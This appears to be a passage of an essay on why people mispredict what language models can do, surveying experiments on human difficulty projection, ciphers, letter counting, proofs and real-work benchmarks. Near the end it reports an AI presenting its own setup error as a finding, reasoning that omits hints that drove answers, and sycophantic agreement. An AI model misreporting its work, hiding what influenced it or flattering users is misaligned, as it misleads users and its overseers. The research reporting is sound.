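[1 − p(θ′, δ)] / [1 − p(θ, δ)]

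has to be smallest on easy tasks. (Dreyfuss and Raux's paper states this last condition the other way round, but their predictions and the standard models of test scores need it in this direction.)

A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a strong candidate answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while a weak candidate does so 90% and 10% of the time. An examiner who initially thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak should reason as follows.

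| What the examiner sees | Chance that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|
| Success on the easy question | 52% |
| Success on the hard question | 83% |
| Failure on the hard question | 36% |
| Failure on the easy question | 9% |

Passing the easy question tells the examiner almost nothing, while failing it is close to damning. This is sound reasoning about people.

The second part of the theory is the projection itself. People know how hard a task is for humans, δᴴ, but have only a vague idea of how hard it is for an AI system, δᴬ. The difficulty they perceive for the AI is a mixture of the two:

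perceived difficulty = λδᴴ + (1 − λ)δᴬ

λ measures how far people project human difficulty onto the AI, from 0 if they see correctly how difficult tasks are for it to 1 if they assume tasks are as difficult for it as for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by modelling a person who starts from human difficulty and adjusts it using unreliable information about the AI. The less reliable the information, the larger λ is. On this account, human projection is a sensible guess by someone who knows little about the AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias. The account also suggests that a useful lesson would have to include reliable information about which tasks are difficult for a model.

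### Predicting ChatGPT's results in mathematics

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans was a poor guide to an AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school, and measured each question's difficulty as the percentage of online participants who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone got right.

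They then paid people for accurate predictions. Each participant solved ten of the questions and estimated the chance that either ChatGPT (for 911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (for 222) had got each one right. The researchers never mentioned difficulty or told either group about the other.

For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, people's predicted chance of success fell by about 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate fell by only about 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero. People expected ChatGPT to get around 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

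The smaller slope for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that people projected only half as much. They also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than humans, and people expect a very able candidate to do well on both easy and hard questions, which could make the slope smaller. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for humans was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

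On average, these people predicted ChatGPT's accuracy well, giving it an 80% chance of being right when it got 82% right. But they could barely tell which questions it would get right. Their estimates accounted for 39% of the variation in how well humans did on each question and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

In the last part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chances on a hard question, saw whether it had got a different question right, and estimated again. As the theory predicts, a success raised their estimates more if the question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The effect was clearer for successes. A success on a question that 80% of people fail raised estimates by about 11 points more than a success on one that 10% fail. A failure on the harder question lowered estimates by about 5 points less than a failure on the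 easier one, a smaller difference than the examiner's table might suggest.

### All or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that delegating work to a model for months and seeing many results need not correct someone's mistaken beliefs about it. They consider a firm with two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard, that can give either kind to humans or to an AI system. They look for stable choices, where the firm's belief about the AI is the one that best fits the results it sees, and its choice is the best one given that belief.

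If the firm fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, giving the AI only one kind of task is never stable. If the AI beats humans on the hard tasks, the firm concludes that it has more ability, which in the ability model makes it better at everything, so the firm hands over the easy tasks too. If the AI loses to humans on the hard tasks, the firm stops using it altogether. Using no AI is always stable, because a firm that never tries it gets no evidence that could change its mind. Using AI for everything is stable if its overall results are good enough, even if humans are better at one kind of task. As the technology improves, such a firm adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

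In one experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to a random person or to an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the questions were at grade-school level and half were at high-school level. People answered 78% of the grade-school questions and 23% of the high-school questions correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly. Participants then chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. The best strategy was to give the AI only the high-school questions.

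The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They presented it to the other 58 as a "black box", described in neutral language without any human references.

| Final choice | Expected successes out of 20 | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard questions only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
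| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| AI for easy questions only, or not at all | 8.9 or 10.1 | about 11% | about 12% |

Over-adoption was less than half as common with the black box (p = .016), and more people made the best choice (p = .046). Giving the AI everything lowered scores by an average of 1.2 correct answers out of 20, while not using it at all would have lowered them by 4.3. Dreyfuss and Raux chose success rates to tempt people to over-adopt, so the experiment can't show how common over-adoption is elsewhere.

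The evidence that more people made the best choice is also weaker than the evidence that fewer over-adopted. An earlier, larger sample of 309 people took almost the same test, but without the labels "grade school" and "high school". Again, fewer people gave the black box everything, but the share making the best choice did not rise. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many had misjudged which questions were harder for humans, so they ran the second sample with labels that made the difficulty clear. The misjudgment is a reasonable explanation for the earlier result, but the improvement still appeared only in the smaller sample, with a p-value just under .05, and only when people had the labels to help them.

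### What the black box changed

Nobody in the black-box group learned how the AI worked, and the label suggests that the machine's workings are hidden. So the result is not evidence for the next-word explanation or any other account of the mechanism. If anything, it suggests that people can drop a misleading assumption about a model without learning a better one.

Removing the human cues may have worked simply by lowering people's expectations. Studies often find that people trust human-like systems more, and before the 60 decisions people expected Morgan to get 89% of the easy questions right, compared with 75% for the black box. By the end, those estimates had fallen to 71% and 61%; the true figure was 66%. People who had dealt with Morgan now rated it about level with humans on easy questions (72%), which made it tempting to give those questions to the AI as well. People who had dealt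 with the black box rated humans well ahead, at 69%, and chose correctly even though they had underestimated the AI.

Two findings suggest that lower expectations don't fully explain the difference in over-adoption. The difference remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for people's initial expectations. Also, in the larger sample, people who thought Morgan was good at easy questions tended to think it was good at hard ones, even after all 60 decisions. With the black box, this link had almost disappeared by the end. People were judging the two kinds of question separately, as expected if projection was weaker.

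The two presentations had several differences, including the name, logo, wording and typing effect, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. In the pitches that Inie and colleagues tested, a few human-like words made little difference to which products people trusted. Dreyfuss and Raux changed much more than the wording, and they measured which tasks people delegated rather than which product they preferred. A chatbot company could try the same test by removing the name and typing effect for some of its users and comparing what each group asks the chatbot to do.

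### Mistakes no person would make

Besides projecting human difficulty onto a model, people may judge its mistakes by whether a sensible person could have made them. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches each question to an answer vetted by humans. When Dewey goes wrong, it usually gives good advice on a different question. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, it once explained where in the car to install the seat, and another time it discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

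The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this one. In each pair, two users asked the same thing in different words and got answers that parents rated about equally useless. But one misunderstanding seemed more reasonable than the other. The researchers showed 905 people, nearly all of them parents or hoping to become parents, three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. For half the participants, the useless answers were the more reasonable mistakes.

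| After seeing the mistakes | More reasonable | Less reasonable | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% | .005 |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% | .045 |

Trust fell in both groups, but the fall was 75% larger after the less reasonable mistakes. The figures for later use are less certain because they come from about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

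Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people inferred too much from Dewey's strange mistakes, because most of its answers are very useful. Their evidence for this is incomplete. In all five pairs, parents had also rated the less reasonable answer as slightly less useful, by between 0.1 and 0.6 points out of 5. None of these gaps was significant by itself, and the researchers adjusted for them, but the comparison was not perfectly even. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may also be worse overall than one that confuses buying a seat with installing it. To rule that out, they would have to compare two equally accurate chatbots, one of which makes stranger mistakes.

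Strange mistakes are also easier to notice, an advantage that trust ratings don't capture. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that the answer is useless. The same parent is much more likely to act on a more human mistake, such as a plausible but wrong dose of medicine. If people lose more trust over obvious errors than over plausible ones, they may come to prefer systems whose errors are harder to catch.

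### Do newer models fail where people fail?

All of this matters less if the same things are hard for current models as for people, because projecting human difficulty onto a model then gives the right answer. Even in 2023, whether this worked depended on the model. In an appendix, Dreyfuss and Raux report how two other systems did on the same mathematics questions. GPT-4's success fell by about 0.1 points for each point of human difficulty, much like ChatGPT's. The success of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, fell by about 0.3 points, almost exactly the slope people had expected of ChatGPT, so the same predictions would have been right about how steeply Bard's results fell.

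Recent evidence shows more overlap than the ChatGPT result suggests. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%. Human experts averaged about 20%, but they knew when they were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment to 80% on those they considered very predictable.

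Models were also more accurate on the tasks that experts rated as easier and more predictable, whereas the models' own ratings of difficulty and confidence had little connection with their accuracy. A colleague's rating of a question's difficulty would therefore have helped a scientist decide which predictions to believe more than the model's confidence rating would. But the experts were judging questions in their own fields, and a layperson could not have made the same judgements.

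Other studies also find a partial match between human and model performance. *HUME* (2025) compared humans and models on 19 task-language combinations and found a correlation of 0.52 between their scores (0.47 for GPT-5). *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of confusing sentence by difficulty for humans and for models. Larger models generally came closer to the human ranking, and the correlation reached 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini. With only seven kinds, though, a couple of swaps in the order would change that figure a lot.

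A correlation of this size still leaves many exceptions. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which used word puzzles with spelling rules, 83% of people found the word "loll", but the models missed it 98% of the time. Puzzle difficulty was more similar between models than between any model and people. Seeing one model fail at a puzzle may therefore be a better guide to how another model will do than trying the puzzle oneself.

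As models improve, they more often succeed where people would expect them to fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, each of which had three human judgements. The results for Aya Expanse 32B, a fairly small model, matched what people would expect from human performance. It solved 47% of the puzzles that all three judgements got right and 18% of those that all three got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three got wrong. The researchers reviewed these successes by hand and found no single explanation for them.

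Researchers also mean different things by "hard for people". *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools studies of models that grade pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how much human graders disagreed about a question and how badly models graded it. It advises against anthropomorphising difficulty, or assuming that what is hard for people is hard for models. This doesn't contradict the other results, because disagreement between graders often reflects a vague question or marking scheme rather than a question that most people get wrong.

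These studies suggest that how hard people find a task is a useful but rough guide to whether current models will fail at it. It is likely to mislead people most on very easy and very hard tasks, when they assume that a model can't get something trivial wrong or don't ask it something they consider hopeless. None of the newer studies asked ordinary users what they expected, so it is still unknown whether people overestimate how closely models resemble them or whether models now behave as people assumed.

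### Expecting a model to choose as you would

Many requests, such as how much to risk on an investment or give to charity, have no right answer because they depend on what the user wants. A user who delegates such a choice has to predict what the model will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied these predictions with choices about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing money, and playing games of strategy. Participants first made each choice for themselves, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if their prediction was close to GPT-4o's average choice.

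On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected the model to share their own tastes, so that someone who took more risks predicted a more adventurous chatbot. He and colleagues call this self-projection. Both errors fit into one formula for the choice that a user expects from the model:

expected choice = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (how far the model really differs from the average human)

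With accurate beliefs, ρ would be 0 and r would be 1. Suppose the average person would invest $40 out of $100, a cautious user would invest $20, and the model would invest $60. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.25, the user expects the model to invest $35, which is $25 less than it would.

People can delegate too much when they underestimate how far a language model's choice is from their own. In He and colleagues' theoretical model, the harm from delegating grows with the square of that distance. A user with ρ and r both equal to 0.5 expects half the true distance, and therefore a quarter of the true harm. Making the language model behave more like the average person can leave such users worse off, because some who had rightly kept a decision to themselves will now delegate it too soon. People with very unusual tastes may do better than those with slightly unusual ones, because the mismatch is too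 large for them to overlook.

A study by He and colleagues found that people projected their own choices onto GPT-4o about as much as onto other people. This seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, in which people's views of their own performance shaped their estimates of an AI less than their estimates of another person. The results probably differ because the questions did. People have long thought that computers recall facts better than humans do, so they can infer little about a machine's score from their own. They have no such stereotype about how much a chatbot would give to charity, and their own choice is the most readily available example.

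Participants with more experience using generative AI projected their own choices onto the chatbot about as much as the others did, and predicted its choices no more accurately. This makes sense if users rarely find out what a model would have chosen without their guidance. The chatbot in the experiment knew nothing about the person it was choosing for. A real user can tell the model how much risk they want to take, but users who assume it already shares their tastes have the least reason to tell it.

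## Which explanation best predicts what models can and cannot do?

Users who don't know where a model fails tend to guess from what people find hard, or from what they would do themselves. A mechanistic explanation could help them guess better, but only if its predictions are right. One way to check is to work out which tasks should be easy or hard for a model if the explanation is true, then see how models do on them. This tests the explanation's predictions, but not whether people who hear the explanation would make them, and a lay user may never think of them.

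### Likely sentences and unlikely ones

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made the most careful predictions based on the next-word explanation. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.) They reasoned about models as a biologist reasons about animals. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, remembers places better than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. Similarly, a system trained to predict Internet text should show signs of that task in everything else it does. They predicted that a model would do better when a task is common in Internet text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task.

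Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, A becomes N. Anyone who knows the rule can decode a silly sentence as easily as a sensible one. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by swapping in odd words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and very unlikely ones by shuffling the words in those versions. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

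Bayes' rule shows why this might happen:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the code, and the second is how likely the answer is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so the second factor makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives several answers some chance of fitting, so the more likely sentence has an advantage.

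In one test, the researchers changed "others" to "otters" in a sentence about collaborating with others, and GPT-4 decoded the enciphered word as "others". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coded letters favour "otters" by 20 to 1, but "others" is 1,000 times as likely in that position. The model will then favour "others" by 50 to 1. If it were better at the cipher, so that the letters favoured "otters" by 100,000 to 1, it would correctly favour "otters" by 100 to 1.

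The mistakes fit this account well. With a shift of 10, which is rare, GPT-4 often wrote a famous saying instead of decoding the text. It decoded one sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's best-known speech. When a model can recover almost nothing from the coded text, its output depends mostly on which sentences people tend to write.

Common tasks also went better than rare ones of the same difficulty.

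| GPT-4 in 2023 | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Multiply a number and add another | × 9/5, + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |

In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order comes up slightly more often than ascending order. Sorting numbers therefore served as a check on whether going backwards was itself the problem. It was not, since GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% ascending and 80% descending).

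McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that they expected models to fail and used no special prompting, so their figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would run into these mistakes. They claim only that some tasks are harder for a model than others, not that a model can't do them. Within those limits, the result is impressive support for the next-word explanation, because its predictions were specific and would have surprised most people.

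Unlike a general warning, it also gives users a reason to doubt some answers more than others. A model is more likely to go wrong where the truth is unusual, such as a rare surname that resembles a common one or a familiar puzzle with one detail changed. These mistakes are hard to notice because they look right. "Others" reads better than "otters", so a user who doesn't already know that the right answer is strange will find the wrong one more convincing.

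### Whether the effect persists

The 51% and 13% figures come from an older version of GPT-4, from June 2023. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on a preview version of o1, the OpenAI model that writes a chain of thought before it answers. o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

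Although o1 was far better than GPT-4, it still did much worse on unlikely sentences than on likely ones, with a gap of 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. A better model can have a larger gap. A model that can't do a task at all fails on both likely and unlikely answers, and a perfect one succeeds on both, so the gap should be widest somewhere in between.

o1 mostly did as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. It spelled words from the second letters of other words with 99.9% accuracy. But when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance with lists of words that all began with "i", it again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Second letters were also still harder for it than first letters, and it compensated by writing many more tokens of hidden reasoning to reach almost the same accuracy.

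Later tests show the same pattern. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o decoded every message with a shift of 3, the classic Caesar cipher, but 80% of those with a shift of 6 and 68% of those with a shift of 9. It did worse on nonsense words, even with a shift of 3. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating step-by-step instructions for a task. It finds that these instructions help models most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they state how to continue past the end of the alphabet.

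None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. The reasoning behind the effect suggests that those models no longer show it on easy ciphers but do show it on tasks they can only just do. If so, models will still tend to be worse at unlikely answers, but there will be no fixed list of tasks where this happens.

### Counting letters

For years, people often tested chatbots by asking how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and many models wrongly answered two. The next-word explanation gives no reason to expect this mistake. Someone who has heard that a model works with words might even expect it to be especially good at questions about them.

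Tokens better explain why models can miscount the letters in a word. GPT-4's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives a number for each piece, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's. The model has to learn that separately, as it learns that Berlin is in Germany.

Models do know something about spelling, though people sometimes conclude that they don't because they can't see letters. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, it got 99.9% of them right. Models miscount letters because they have to recall and count them in one go, without writing anything down. If a model first writes the word out letter by letter, the letters become separate tokens and are much easier to count. Reasoning models can do this before they answer, which has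 made miscounting far less common.

The next-word explanation accounts for a different kind of counting error. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29. The number 30 appears much more often in text than 29 does. A user would need to know about tokenisation to expect trouble with letters inside words, and about next-word prediction to expect miscounts that favour common numbers.

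### What a training objective does not limit

So far the next-word explanation has predicted errors well. Many people also use it to predict that models will never really calculate, plan or reason, because they are trained only to predict the next word. Bergstrom and West draw a similar conclusion in their lesson, where they warn readers not to think models are capable of logical reasoning.

Predicting the next word well can require almost any skill. Suppose a model has to predict what follows "47 × 83 =" in a training document, and treat the answer as a single token for simplicity. The model's penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A model that can estimate only the answer's approximate number of digits, and spreads its guesses evenly over 1,000 numbers, gets a penalty of about 10 bits. A model that can multiply and gives 3,901 a probability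 of 99% gets a penalty of about 0.014 bits. The objective therefore favours learning to multiply. Similarly, following the game helps a model predict a chess commentary, and working out who did it helps a model predict a detective story.

A sceptic can reply that this shows the skill would be useful but doesn't show that training produces it. Multiplication problems make up very little of the Internet, and a network can reduce its penalty on most text with simpler tricks. This is a good reply, and the temperature example supports it. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit takes the same steps as multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, yet in 2023 GPT-4 got the conversion right a third of the time and never got the other calculation right, so what it had learned was narrower than arithmetic.

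But the sceptic's reply is about what a particular model happened to learn, which only tests can settle. It doesn't support a general claim about what next-word predictors can achieve. McCoy and colleagues use human back pain as a comparison. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, and many humans get back pain because they walk on two. Their ancestry explains the pain, but it would be wrong to infer from it that humans can't walk upright. The word "just" in "it just predicts the next word" can lead people to make the same kind of mistake about language models.

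### What post-training changes

Post-training further weakens the argument from the objective, because next-word prediction is no longer the only objective. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) mathematically analyse a simple case, in which a model must say whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. Most of the training examples give only the answer, and a few work through the string step by step. A model trained only to predict the next token needs enormous amounts of data or computation to learn the task from this data. If it is then trained with reinforcement learning, it can learn the task and generalise.

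As a rough illustration, suppose the pretrained model copies the mixture. It works through the string 10% of the time and is always right when it does. The other 90% of the time it guesses, and half its guesses are right. Of every 100 attempts, 55 earn a reward, and 10 of those 55 (18%) are worked solutions. If training moves the model to that new mixture and the process repeats, the odds of a worked solution double every round, so the share of worked solutions rises to 31%, then 47%, then 64%.

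The next-word explanation is still literally true after this training, but a likely token is now one that has tended to lead to right answers. A user who takes "likely next word" to mean "what people usually say" is right about a pretrained model but out of date about a chat product.

In this example, reinforcement learning needed some worked solutions to start from, and it could only make the model do more often what it already did occasionally after pretraining. That may be part of why o1 still had trouble with unlikely sentences. McCoy and colleagues conclude that predicting a system's behaviour from its training requires considering every stage of that training.

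### What the parrot gets right and wrong

Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because, they argued, a model trained only on linguistic form has no access to meaning and no picture of its reader. Most people who repeat the phrase use it to predict what models can do. Since a parrot repeats what it has heard, they expect a model to repeat and recombine its training data but not to plan ahead or produce anything both new and correct.

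In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested directly whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. They traced which of the model's internal features affected its output. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to some recognisable idea. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green".

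The model had chosen a word in advance and written a line that led to it. So a system that writes one word at a time can still plan further ahead. The researchers say their methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this result doesn't show that models always plan, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that they can't.

The same research has some bearing on meaning. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, then answered in the right one. These shared features aren't tied to the written forms of any one language. Bender could still reply that they connect words only with other words, not with the world. Whether that counts as understanding is a philosophical question that users don't need to settle to decide whether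 to trust an answer.

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is much harder to reconcile with the popular reading of the phrase. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is intractably hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read it and reported that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that researchers had relied on. Another result was a faster way to multiply matrices, which used a completely different approach from earlier records.

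In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Aaronson (2026) responded with a post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The title was meant to mock the phrase "stochastic parrots", but many readers missed the irony and defended the models against the insult. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard it is to calculate a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives bounds for both results, which show that Anthropic's is slightly stronger.

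A proof checker can only reject steps, so something else has to propose good ones often enough for the search to succeed. Given enough random attempts, blind recombination with a checker would eventually produce a proof, but no feasible number of attempts would reach one millions of lines long. The parrot explanation, "It can only recombine what it has read," is either false of these models or true in a sense that also covers human mathematicians, who build new proofs from old pieces too.

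Bender and colleagues' actual claim fits this evidence better. A formal proof is a rare kind of text whose correctness depends on form alone, and Lean checks it by applying formal rules, without using the meaning of terms such as "prime number". A system with no access to meaning could therefore, in principle, excel at writing formal proofs. Moshkovitz also complained that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that it cited earlier work without saying why the work applied. These faults are weak evidence for Bender and colleagues' claim. A writer with no picture of its readers might well produce such a paper, but so might a model trained to write correct proofs and not to make them easy to follow.

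Aaronson notes that by late November, none of the AI results with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, but several without one had. Models from the same generation as those that proved the Riemann Hypothesis also write convincing but incorrect proofs. Someone who has learned to think of models as parrots would doubt all the proofs, and someone impressed by the successes might believe them all.

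### What the reasoning agent gets right and wrong

The reasoning-agent explanation predicts results like these proofs. If a model pursues a goal by thinking through steps, more time and better training should let it solve harder problems, and they have. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives examples outside pure mathematics, including three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch.

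But under this explanation, a model thinks much as a person would, so a model that can do all this should also manage routine office work. The Remote Labor Index tests that prediction by giving AI systems real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the main score is the share of projects where they consider the AI's work at least as good. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) or GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), according to the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

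This is far above the 2.5% that the best system scored when the index came out in October 2025. The strongest model with a published score still falls short of a professional on more than half of the projects. Anyone who uses such a figure to decide what to delegate has to keep it up to date, since people taught from a lesson written a year earlier would have learned that models fail at nearly all of this work.

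The kinds of projects models fail at matter more for judging an explanation than the number they fail at. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers somewhat older models, success rates were no lower on projects that take professionals longer, and if anything were slightly higher. Models could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at some things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time. Someone who thought of the model as a capable colleague would have wrongly predicted that it was more likely to succeed at short jobs than long ones.

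Some of the failures are also unlike those of an equally talented colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own research organisation and graded the results as they would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, doing better on well-defined tasks than on those that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Human researchers make that kind of mistake too, but one who could help to settle famous conjectures would probably notice that the experiment was set up wrongly.

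Newer tests had the same outcome. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met one small organisation's standard for employees. The tasks all came from that organisation, and the standard is strict, because work that meets most of the requirements still fails. Still, together with the freelance projects, these results show that excelling at proofs is poor evidence of competence at other tasks.

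### When the steps on the page are not the steps taken

The reasoning-agent explanation also implies that a model can tell you how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a counterexample when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

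Unlike the explanation in that example, a reasoning model's steps are written before its answer, but they can also leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. In the other cases, a user reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the chosen option with no mention of the hint that led the model to choose it.

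How closely a model's answer follows from its written steps seems to depend on what the steps contain. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compares models by how often they write out the current state of the problem. When models did so after every step, at most 3% of their correct answers came after incorrect reasoning, even when the researchers disturbed the reasoning partway through. If the researchers inserted a state from a different problem, these models continued from it, which shows that they were using the written state. Models that never wrote out the state were no more accurate than models that answered directly. They often reached the right answer after wrong steps, so their written reasoning mostly did not produce their answers.

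Models need written reasoning to produce long proofs, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as a performance. The proof assistant Lean can also check every line of a proof, regardless of what the model was doing internally. But users usually see a summary in ordinary prose, with steps missing and nothing to check it against, and written reasoning is least informative in that form. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled", even after a reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in one attempt.

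### A model playing a character

A less well-known explanation handles some of these cases better. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Pretraining teaches a model to continue all sorts of dialogue between all sorts of people. A prompt and some post-training then lead it to continue one particular dialogue, between a user and a helpful assistant. On this view, the user is talking to a character, not to an underlying agent with views of its own.

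The game of twenty questions illustrates this. A person playing it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model can say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Until it has to name an object, the model is better described as maintaining many possible characters, each with a different object in mind.

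The role-play account predicts that a model will often go along with its user's mistakes. In most written conversations, a polite helper doesn't call a client's confident claim nonsense, so a model playing that part should tend to agree too. A reasoning agent, by contrast, should correct the user, at least when it knows better.

Models tend to agree with users. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models questions from fictional users who first described themselves and their opinions. On philosophy questions, the largest model gave the answer that matched the user's views more than 90% of the time. In Koyuturk and colleagues' study of survival rankings, GPT-4o similarly repeated many of its users' errors.

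This doesn't prove the role-play account, because post-training offers a simpler explanation. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, so training on their choices rewards agreement. Both explanations are probably right, because Perez and colleagues saw about as much agreement in models that had only been through pretraining, which can't be explained by reward but can be explained by the model continuing a dialogue in character.

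Later work has found something like characters inside the models. For *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that go with particular traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. When they strengthened the sycophancy pattern in two small models, the models became more flattering. The role-play account also makes sense of Claude's description of how it adds. When asked to explain a sum, the character gives the explanation a helpful person would give.

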